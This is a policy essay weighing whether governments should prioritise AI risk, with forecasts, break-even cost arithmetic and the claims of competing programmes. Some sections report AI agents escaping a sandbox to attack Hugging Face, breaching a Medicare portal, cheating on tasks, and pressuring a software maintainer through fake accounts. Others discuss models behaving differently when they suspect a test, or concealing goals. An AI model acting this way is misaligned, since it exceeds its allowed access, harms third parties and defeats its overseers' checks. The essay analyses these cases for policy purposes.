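# Whether governments should make AI risk a priority, and how officials can be persuaded to act

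## What counts as a government priority

Governments have limited money, staff and attention. In recent years scientists, campaigners and some heads of government have argued that some of these should go to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). A large administration might create a new agency, while a small one may have to move staff from other work. For example, a digital ministry might have six professional staff to run the government's websites, manage the contract for the national identity system and respond when a hospital's network goes down. Moving one of them to AI risk would take up a sixth of the ministry's capacity and delay other work.

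### AI risk and frontier AI

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An unlikely but enormous harm can therefore be a greater risk than a minor harm that is almost certain.

The harm can come from misuse, malfunction or AI's wider effects on society. Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their hacking operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

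A malfunction occurs when an AI system fails to do what its developer or user intended. Malfunctions range from a chatbot inventing a court case to loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 political leaders signed that September, refers to recent cases in which AI systems bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those cases are more serious than an invented court case, but they are not necessarily loss of control in the strictest sense, which the scientific report reserves for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

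AI can also have wider effects when nobody misuses it and it works as intended. For example, employers may want fewer junior writers because AI drafts the copy. The same report found early signs of lower demand for junior workers in some occupations, but no effect on total employment.

The report's name for this last category is "systemic risks", but the EU's AI Act uses that phrase for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models, whatever the cause. An official who reads both documents could easily assume the phrase means the same thing in both.

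Some harms also fit more than one category. The National reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI linked chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. This looks like a malfunction in a single conversation, but more like a social effect across the more than one billion people who use conversational AI every week. How officials classify the problem may determine whether a consumer regulator or a health ministry is responsible for it.

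Extreme AI risk is the risk of AI causing harm on a national or global scale. Much of the argument for government action concerns this risk, mainly in relation to frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time (those that can do many kinds of task). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a group from Beijing institutions with international contributors, uses a slightly wider definition that also covers leading specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on frontier models. It defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, so a model that was frontier AI two years ago may be ordinary now.

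Companies from the United States and China develop almost all the leading AI models, according to the UN panel's findings as reported by UN News (2026). The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Many developing countries depend on technology that they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, which covers the same findings.

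By the start of 2026, AI systems had passed professional licensing exams in law and medicine, written working software and answered doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. By November, the World Internet Conference was describing a shift from systems that produce text towards agents that carry out work, planning multi-step jobs and using other software with little human intervention.

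### Knowing, saying, attending, paying

A minister can be aware of AI risk and do nothing about it. Awareness is the easiest condition to meet and the hardest to observe from outside. A public statement is easier to observe because it is dated and signed, but making one can require almost nothing of a government.

A place on the agenda is harder to get. The political scientist John Kingdon defined an agenda as the list of subjects or problems to which government officials, and people outside government who are close to them, are paying "some serious attention at any given time" (quoted in *What Enables and Constrains the Inclusion of the Social Determinants of Health*). The list is short because senior people have little time, and no item is guaranteed to stay on it. *Towards an explanatory framework for national level maternal health policy agenda item*, a study of maternal health policy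 in Ghana, adds a narrower "decision agenda" of items that are up for active decision. Items could disappear even from the decision agenda, and the researchers had to create a category for those with no recorded decision, further discussion or action.

A problem is a government priority when it wins scarce public resources over competing problems. *Prioritizing Surgical Care on National Health Agendas*, which compares Papua New Guinea, Uganda and Sierra Leone, uses a more detailed definition from earlier work by Jeremy Shiffman and Stephanie Smith. Under that definition, a problem has political priority when leaders express sustained concern about it in public and in private, governments enact policies that offer widely embraced strategies to address it, and governments allocate money in proportion to its gravity.

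The last condition is hard to apply to AI risk. Researchers can roughly count deaths from untreated surgical conditions, but people who have thought hard about extreme AI risk disagree very widely about its size. Nobody can say what budget would be proportionate without first settling that disagreement. It seems better to ask whether the problem has received any attention or resources at all, and from whom.

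AI can be on a government's agenda without AI risk being a priority, as American states show. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 of the 50 states had set up a committee to study AI, and that 18 had published at least one committee report. By Kingdon's definition, AI was on the agenda in those states. But the 18 reports the researchers coded covered benefits more than risks, and their discussion of risks tended to be cursory and unspecific. Attention to AI may still lead to legislation. The researchers cite earlier work in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, though this is a correlation, and states already inclined to regulate may also be the ones that set up committees.

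### Testing for priority

Five things would show an outsider that AI risk has become a priority.

- **An owner:** a named official or unit answers for it.
- **A budget line:** the published accounts set money aside for it.
- **Staff:** at least one person has it as their job, as opposed to an interest they pursue on Friday afternoons.
- **A legal duty:** a law obliges some public body to act on it.
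- **An entry in the national risk register:** the government's list of the risks it plans for, which in a proper register gives each risk a rank, an owner and a plan for reducing it.

None of the five proves that the work is good, since an owner can be idle and a law can go unused. For this reason, when the World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, its researchers wanted records of enforcement, incident response or exercises as evidence of implementation, and did not accept the adoption of a rule.

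The results suggest that governments find it easier to join international efforts than to commit resources. Fourteen of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements, in the assessment's terms, for taking part in international mechanisms and standards. Seven had them for organisation, resources and implementation. The criteria for that indicator are close to the five tests and include a permanent body or post, a public budget, training for civil servants and published audits.

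The figure of seven may slightly overstate how many governments treat AI as a priority. A country could qualify without a dedicated budget if it had a permanent AI post, binding rules for its own departments' use of AI and a training course. The post did not have to deal with extreme risks. The count could also be too low, because the researchers worked from public documents and warn that a failure to find evidence does not prove an arrangement is missing. Only three of the 24 countries were low- or lower-middle-income, so the results are limited evidence about poorer countries, whose governments would find it hardest to spare a post.

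Most governments fall somewhere between meeting all five tests and meeting none, and two kinds of case are awkward.

A government that only signs a declaration on AI would fail all five tests. In the September call published by the President of the Republic of Finland, for example, the signatories, including the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, ask companies, governments and UN members to act, but a leader could sign it without naming an official or finding any money. Signing is a public statement, and if it took a real discussion in the leader's office, AI risk may have spent a few days on the agenda. A civil servant who wants a post next year can still attach the signed declaration to the request. It makes sense to check after a budget cycle whether the government meets any of the five tests.

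The opposite case is a government that funds defences against AI-assisted hacking but never uses the words "AI risk". The World Internet Conference would probably give it little credit, since its researchers counted rules and reporting channels only if they specifically addressed AI, and excluded general cybersecurity rules. There is good reason to be strict, because almost every government spends something on cybersecurity, and if all of that counted, almost every government would qualify as prioritising AI risk without intending to.

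But the words officials use matter less than why they spend the money. If they base the programme's size or design on what AI lets attackers do, and would change it if that changed, they have made one form of AI misuse a priority. If they would have bought the same firewalls anyway, they have not, even though the country is somewhat safer. In either case, the government has done nothing about loss of control or AI's help with biological weapons, so it has not made AI risk in general a priority.

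Assigning one person to AI risk is a larger commitment for a ministry of six than assigning fifty is for a government that employs half a million. Counting posts or dollars without adjusting for size misses this, and tends to make poor countries look indifferent to the risk.

### Which officials can decide what

"Persuading the government" usually means persuading a particular person, and the powers differ. Constitutions vary, but the usual division runs roughly as follows.

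Legislators pass the laws, so they alone can create most legal duties. They also approve the budget and can summon ministers and embarrass them. But they generally cannot reassign staff in the digital ministry, and in many parliamentary systems ordinary members cannot propose new spending, a power reserved for the government.

Ministers can decide who is responsible for an issue, reassign staff within their departments, sign declarations and take proposals to cabinet. For money beyond the department's existing budget, they need the finance minister, who may never have heard the case for prioritizing AI risk and has heard many cases for other spending. Ministers also leave office, and a priority that only one minister was pursuing ends when that minister goes.

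Career civil servants stay when ministers change. They write the briefings, decide which papers reach the minister and in what order, and usually compile the risk register. In the six-person ministry, the most senior of them could probably free half of somebody's week for AI risk without asking anyone. But civil servants cannot create a legal duty, and they would struggle to protect that time if a new minister wanted it for other work.

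Regulators enforce the law within the mandate the legislature has given them. Even where no AI law exists, a data-protection, consumer or competition authority may be able to restrict a particular AI product under its existing powers. The World Internet Conference counts such decisions as regulatory action on AI. A regulator could therefore be the first official in a country to take binding action on AI, though only on the harms its mandate covers.

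### Income groups and the "Global South"

How much these officials can commit depends heavily on how rich their country is. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person, which is roughly the total income of a country's residents divided by its population. The thresholds below are from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) and apply from July 2026 to June 2027. The examples come from the World Bank's country lists, with the changes of July 2026.

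| Group | Income per person in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Uganda, Sierra Leone, Rwanda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | China, South Africa, Viet Nam |
| High | More than $14,375 | United States, Singapore, Chile |

"Lower-income countries" are those in the low and lower-middle income groups. The classification helps to determine which countries can get cheap loans and development aid. It is a crude guide to what a ministry can manage, because a country can move up when its statistics are revised, which adds no staff to its civil service. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Jordan rose to upper-middle income after its statisticians found the economy to be nearly 10 per cent larger than they had thought. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut the estimate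 of its population by 11.7 per cent, which raised its estimated income per person.

"Global South" is a different, looser set of countries. UN Trade and Development broadly defines it as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. That includes China, which builds frontier AI, and high-income countries such as Singapore, Chile, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A finding about officials in the "Global South" may therefore rest partly on people in Beijing or Abu Dhabi, who can assign whole institutes to a question for which the small ministry has at most one person.

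## The case for making AI risk a priority, premise by premise

Anyone with access to a government's accounts and staff list can check whether it treats AI risk as a priority. Whether it should is a harder question. The argument that it should has five premises:

1. Severe harm from AI is plausible.
2. Developers' own incentives leave too much of that risk in place.
3. Government action can reduce it.
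4. Delay is costly, or the harm is irreversible.
5. The next unit of public effort does more good here than in its next best use.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. A minister could believe that AI might kill a great many people and still reasonably spend nothing on it if nothing the ministry could do would change the odds, or if the same money would save more lives in rural clinics. The comparison with clinics depends as much on the other uses of public money as on AI, so AI risk could still be a lower priority even if the other four premises were true.

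### AI agents in real systems

Until recently, people who thought AI could plausibly cause severe harm had to rely mostly on thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. In 2026 they could also cite AI agents that had attacked other people's computer systems.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach is good evidence that an AI company's agent can get into a government health system without the government knowing for months. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because its effects were small and a break-in alone does not show that OpenAI would have been unable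 to stop the agent.

A larger attack followed in July, during one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. The agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *Paul Christiano*, a Bulgarian news report from Fakti.bg. They divided the work among themselves. OpenAI said it had changed its approach to testing as a result.

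People read this episode very differently. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In Wiblin's summary, the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. Those are large exceptions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

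Whether an AI system acts of its own volition hardly matters to an official who has to protect a hospital network. It matters more for loss of control, because a takeover would require systems that keep pursuing a goal while people try to stop them. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano explained that the agents were cheating to get a good mark. This is some evidence that training can produce systems that break rules for a goal nobody intended, but not that those systems could resist a determined shutdown.

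Christiano also cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that examines advanced models, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says that in July an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Its staff had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left internet access on, so the set-up differed from what ordinary customers would have used.

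To test whether the model attacked because it took the exercise for a game, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may not behave well otherwise.

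### Short forecasts and long ones

None of these incidents caused harm on a national scale. Estimates of how likely such harm is must rely on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely.

Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and nobody, including the US president, could stop them. He thought the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He expects the actual risk to be lower because he does not expect them to go that fast, but he still calls it exceptionally high.

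He acknowledged that no such number is based on a model or a set of comparable past events. His earlier figures are also hard to compare with this one. In 2023 he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance, with no deadline, of a takeover in which many or most humans die, as quoted in Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023). In September 2026 he put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae. Two months later he described the risk in stronger terms but gave no percentage.

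One change was the speed of progress. Christiano pointed to a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours each. By November, AI systems completed about 40 per cent of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier. He also thought AI had advanced mathematics more in October than the whole field had advanced in the previous decade.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in the United States, brought its forecasts forward the same month. It relied heavily on work by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive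 version of their model had given that outcome less than a 4 per cent chance.

They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Most of their simpler extrapolations also point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of them use data from the same company.

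These forecasts are about capability. A catastrophe would also require, above all, that the systems have harmful goals and that people fail to contain them. Lifland and colleagues believe companies are not on track to prevent this, but METR's measurements of speed do little to support that separate judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports much longer timelines in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, it asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

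The definitions do not explain the gap of 20 years or so. If anything, the institute's panel was forecasting an easier milestone, since the AI Futures Project's version requires AI to outperform the very best people. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the panel answered before the summer's incidents and METR's estimate. The short forecasts have also changed a good deal. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleagues had pushed their forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, as HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported. By spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A ministry that based a five-year plan on the January forecast would have wanted to revise it twice before the end of the year.

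An official can weigh several forecasts instead of choosing one. Suppose she gives the AI Futures Project's forecast a one in five chance of being right and uses the middle of its range, 50 per cent. Even if she assumes that every other forecast gives no chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, she would put the overall chance at 10 per cent. Such AI would not necessarily cause a disaster, but a 10 per cent chance of it is high enough that ignoring it would be strange.

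The disagreement about extinction is at least as wide. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI follow human values, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible near-term path to extinction, Antena 3 reported, although he accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. He therefore accepts a weaker version of the premise, which would still concern a health or interior ministry.

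Better evidence could narrow some of this disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capability will grow and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but the finding is mildly encouraging because officials can collect evidence on both points, while they could do little about a clash of values.

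### AI as a normal technology

The best-developed case against urgency comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that new methods can appear quickly in a laboratory, but that turning them into useful products and changing how organisations work tends to take decades. Hospitals, banks and other users with a lot to lose move slowest, partly because regulators make them. This delay gives society time to notice and fix problems.

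They also distinguish capability from power. A model may be superb at planning, but it does not control an electricity grid until someone connects it to one. They regard catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, with disastrous results) as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They advise governments to build resilience, for instance through better cyber defences, and to avoid drastic steps such as restricting who may have powerful models.

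Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the dispute. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project, they accepted that AI able to do practically everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Both groups agreed that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is unsolved, and that governments should build the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. They still disagree largely about whether AI that capable is close.

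Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, answered some of the same points a year before the essay appeared, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that matching the best human AI researchers would be enough to make AI dangerous, even if it lacked some other human abilities. A company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of one system without a break and use them to build better systems. Slow adoption elsewhere would not hold this back, because it doesn't depend on hospitals or banks using AI.

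I find this the most serious difficulty for the normal-technology view.

The 2026 incidents support the same point on a smaller scale, since neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had chosen to adopt the agents that broke in. However, AI research has its own bottlenecks. Christiano himself told his audience that it is messier than mathematics and more constrained by computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Better cyber defences, the remedy Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, would also help against break-ins.

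Bengio argues that because the stakes are so high, those who see no cause for worry should have to provide very strong evidence of safety, and he thinks the usual reassurances fall well short. That is a good reason not to treat the probability as zero, but it doesn't help decide whether the probability is 1 per cent or 30. Officials need a rough estimate to decide how to divide a budget.

### Why developers leave too much of the risk in place

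AI companies have commercial reasons to prevent some harms. If a company's model leaks customers' files, those customers leave and may sue. The incentive weakens when the harm falls on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, which economists call an externality. Bengio compares AI risk with the climate damage from fossil fuels and with thalidomide, a drug that remained profitable while patients suffered the side effects.

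A company can profit from releasing an AI model early even when the expected cost to the world is greater than the company's gain. To use invented figures, suppose releasing a model three months early is worth $2 billion to a company and adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion, so the company ought to wait. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. Releasing early therefore leaves it at least $1.5 billion better off on average, even if nobody at the company is reckless or dishonest.

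Competition makes waiting even harder. If one company delays and its rival releases a similar model anyway, the world is barely safer and the cautious company loses its market. Each might prefer that both wait, but neither wants to wait alone. Countries face the same problem. The L.A. Times reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of racing recklessly to build systems they cannot fully control.

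Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow the automation of AI research. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) lists the letter among several such appeals. People would have less need to ask a government for help if they could easily slow down by themselves. Breakthrough Journal recounts, without endorsing, the less flattering explanation that industry leaders want relief from the enormous sums they are spending. Both explanations could be true, and a desire to spend less would not remove the externality.

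This premise is strongest for extreme AI risk, where the losses could far exceed anything a company could pay. It is weaker for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, since the user can complain or switch to a competitor.

### How much governments could change

Companies do too little about AI risk, but governments might not do better. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the risk under different amounts of political will. In Plan D, which is close to the present situation, companies race while a few people inside each of them work on safety. In Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement to slow AI development. He put the risk of AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A.

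He has since revised the second figure. Greenblatt co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. There he still gives about 45 per cent for Plan D, but now gives about 19 per cent for Plan A, so the cut from Plan D to Plan A is now 58 per cent. Measured in percentage points, the benefit shrank by nearly a third in less than a year, before any government had tried the plan.

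Greenblatt's judgement deserves some weight. He came second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But the contest tested predictions that came due within a year, and nobody has a record of predicting how treaties affect superintelligence. His co-author Eli Lifland made a fuller comparison, which Hamamoto summarises:

| Plan, if attempted from early 2029 | Lifland's chance of avoiding takeover |
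|---|---|
| D: companies race at nearly full speed | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety, without new regulation | 40% |
| C+: domestic regulation buys somewhat more time | 45% |
| B: the United States sabotages China's programme and spends the lead on safety | 50% |
| A: a verified international slowdown | 72% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. If they are roughly right, domestic regulation adds only 5 percentage points to what a cautious company could achieve by itself, and the international agreement adds another 27. The agreement is also the measure governments are least likely to manage. The authors put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3 and 15 per cent.

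An agreement could also collapse. The writer Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario, notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and that the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. Even a successful Plan A would leave considerable danger. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe under it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Some government action could make matters worse. Plan B carries a high risk of war, according to the scenario.

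The estimates therefore give moderate support to the claim that governments as a group could reduce the risk, but we can infer much less from them about what one ministry can do. By Greenblatt's revised figures, a campaign that made the world one percentage point more likely to follow Plan A instead of Plan D would lower takeover risk by 0.26 percentage points, which would be a remarkable achievement for a small country. Protection against misuse is more achievable, since a government can secure its own hospitals without anyone else's agreement.

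### Acting before the evidence is clear

A government that acts now may spend money on the wrong problem, but if it waits for clear evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The International AI Safety Report calls this the evidence dilemma.

People who favor waiting to regulate AI usually argue that the evidence will improve. A rule written for the models of 2024 might have missed the agents of 2026, and rules are hard to change once officials and companies have built careers and compliance departments around them. Advocates of "evidence-based AI policy" therefore want a high standard of proof before governments regulate. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk. They note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in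 the 1980s delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. The paper proposes starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to report incidents and document tests.

I think the second group has the better of this argument, mainly because of who holds the evidence.

The companies hold much of the evidence, so outsiders cannot just wait for it to accumulate. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its estimate of the pace of progress, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Australia had to wait three months to learn about a breach of its own system.

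Some failures may also stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's example of an AI system that has the wrong goals, understands its situation and conceals the problem until it no longer needs to. Tests of such a system would look reassuring until it failed. But this argument can justify dismissing good test results, so anyone who uses it ought to say what evidence would reassure them.

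Slowing down late could also be dangerous. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety, somebody would steal it, because security at the leading companies is too weak. He also doubts that current risk assessments would detect danger in time (Zvi 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Security and risk assessment both take time to improve, and a government could start on them before it knows which forecast is right.

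If a law takes three years to draft, pass and bring into force, a government that starts in 2027 will have it in force in 2030. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, that is already late. On the Forecasting Research Institute's, the government has 17 years or more to spare, and by starting early it has only used some staff time and passed a law that may need amending. Starting too late is therefore the worse error, at least for cheap measures that a later government can undo. A long ban on a useful technology is different, because the lost medical or economic benefits may be large and nobody can recover the years. The time it takes to legislate is a good reason to start early on incident reporting and staff training, but it does not by itself justify the most drastic measures.

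### When a programme is worth its cost

Officials can make some progress without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. They can ask how high it would have to be for a particular programme to pay for itself. This is the break-even probability:

**Break-even yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ (population × share killed × value per life × share of the risk removed)**

In a country of 10 million people, a catastrophe that killed 1 per cent of the population would kill 100,000. If the government values preventing a death at $1 million, the loss would be $100 billion. A programme that costs $10 million a year and cuts the risk by 1 per cent would avoid an expected $1 billion of loss if the catastrophe were otherwise certain that year. The programme is therefore worth its cost if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is above 1 per cent, which is $10 million divided by $1 billion.

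The cut is relative, so a 1 per cent risk falls to 0.99 per cent, not to zero. At the break-even point, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 a year and the programme prevents ten of them, at a cost of $1 million each.

Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The programme costs $1 million a year | 0.1% |
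| The programme costs $50 million a year | 5% |
| The country has 1 million people | 10% |
| The catastrophe kills 0.1% of the population | 10% |
| The catastrophe kills everyone | 0.01% |
| The government values a life at $200,000 | 5% |
| The programme cuts the risk by 10% | 0.1% |
| The programme cuts the risk by 0.1% | 10% |
| The programme cuts the risk by 0.01% | 100% |

The effects of these changes multiply. If the government values a life at $200,000 and the programme cuts the risk by only 0.1 per cent, the break-even probability is 50 per cent a year, and hardly anyone believes the risk is that high. The formula counts only deaths. Including economic damage, or any protection the programme gives against ordinary hackers, would lower the break-even probability, while including the benefits lost by delaying useful AI would raise it.

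Most forecasts cover several years, so comparing them with a yearly threshold requires converting them to yearly chances. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* uses the standard formula, 1 − P = (1 − p)ⁿ, where P is the chance over n years and p is the chance in each year, assumed constant. Hubinger's 10 per cent over ten years becomes about 1.05 per cent a year, and Christiano's September figure of 15 per cent over three years becomes about 5.3 per cent a year.

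Both exceed 1 per cent, and Hubinger was talking about extinction, for which the threshold in the table is only 0.01 per cent. The programme looks like an obvious bargain if $10 million a year removes 1 per cent of the risk, as the calculation assumes. On Greenblatt's revised figures, cutting takeover risk by that much would require making Plan A about 1.7 percentage points more likely and Plan D less likely by the same amount. If a small country's programme instead removed one part in 100,000 of the extinction risk, the break-even probability for its own 10 million people would be 10 per cent a year. An official should probably spend more time questioning the programme's effect than the size of the catastrophe.

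A well-known objection to such arithmetic is that a guessed probability, however small, can justify anything if the imagined harm is large enough. Someone could invent a one-in-a-billion disaster, count trillions of future people among its victims and argue for spending the whole national budget to prevent it. Breakthrough Journal makes the related complaint that seemingly precise claims about AI catastrophe often hide doubtful assumptions.

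The objection has less force against the base case than against its extreme versions, because one per cent a year is not a tiny probability and the example counts only the country's present population. It becomes stronger as the probabilities shrink. If a programme's supposed effect is one part in a million, nobody can tell whether it lowers the risk or slightly raises it, perhaps by driving developers to a less careful country. Multiplying that effect by an enormous harm gives a large expected effect that could be either good or bad.

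A finance ministry can guard against this by asking how the programme would reduce the harm, step by step, and by asking for a range instead of a single figure. It can also apply the same formula to pandemics, floods and other disasters. A programme has a weak case for public money if its benefits exceed its costs only when every estimate is at the most favourable end of its range. A programme whose benefits exceed its costs on middling assumptions is worth the money, though a vaccination campaign that prevents a death for $10,000 would still save a hundred times as many lives for the same amount.

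## Competing claims on government: present harms and growth

### The next best use of the money

Even a programme that is worth its cost may do less good than another use of the same money, and one prominent estimate of how much to spend on extreme AI risk leaves this comparison out. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, modelled a society that divides its income between ordinary consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. His back-of-the-envelope version multiplies three numbers:

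**Spending on the risk ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of a life in years of consumption**

Jones, an economist at Stanford, put the effectiveness of spending at 0.01, meaning that spending 1 per cent more makes the risk 0.01 per cent smaller than it was. He put the risk at 1 per cent over two decades. He valued a life at 180 years of consumption, because US agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three figures gives 1.8 per cent, so the United States could justify spending nearly 2 per cent of its GDP each year on reducing the risk.

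Jones also ran a fuller model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it. Even 1 per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones told Gilson that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

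Jones's estimates are less useful to a finance minister than their size suggests. In his model, people consume whatever they do not spend on reducing AI risk, so this spending never competes with a vaccination campaign. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would greatly reduce the risk, which is more plausible for the United States than for a country with no frontier AI developers to regulate.

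Some competing programmes are very cheap. Copenhagen Consensus (2025), a think tank that ranks public programmes by benefit per dollar, estimates that restricting tobacco, alcohol, salt and trans fats and providing the most cost-efficient care for chronic disease could save 1.5 million lives a year for $4.4 billion. That is about $2,900 a life, or 3,400 lives for $10 million.

In the break-even example, the $10 million AI programme cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 per cent, so it would save only 1,000 lives even if the catastrophe were certain without it. It would match the health programme only under much bolder assumptions, such as a 3.4 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills all 10 million people in the country.

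Copenhagen Consensus also estimates that putting public tenders, contracts and payments online would return $125 for every dollar spent, mostly because governments would pay lower prices. In a small country with a six-person digital ministry, the same staff who might work on AI risk would probably have to build that system.

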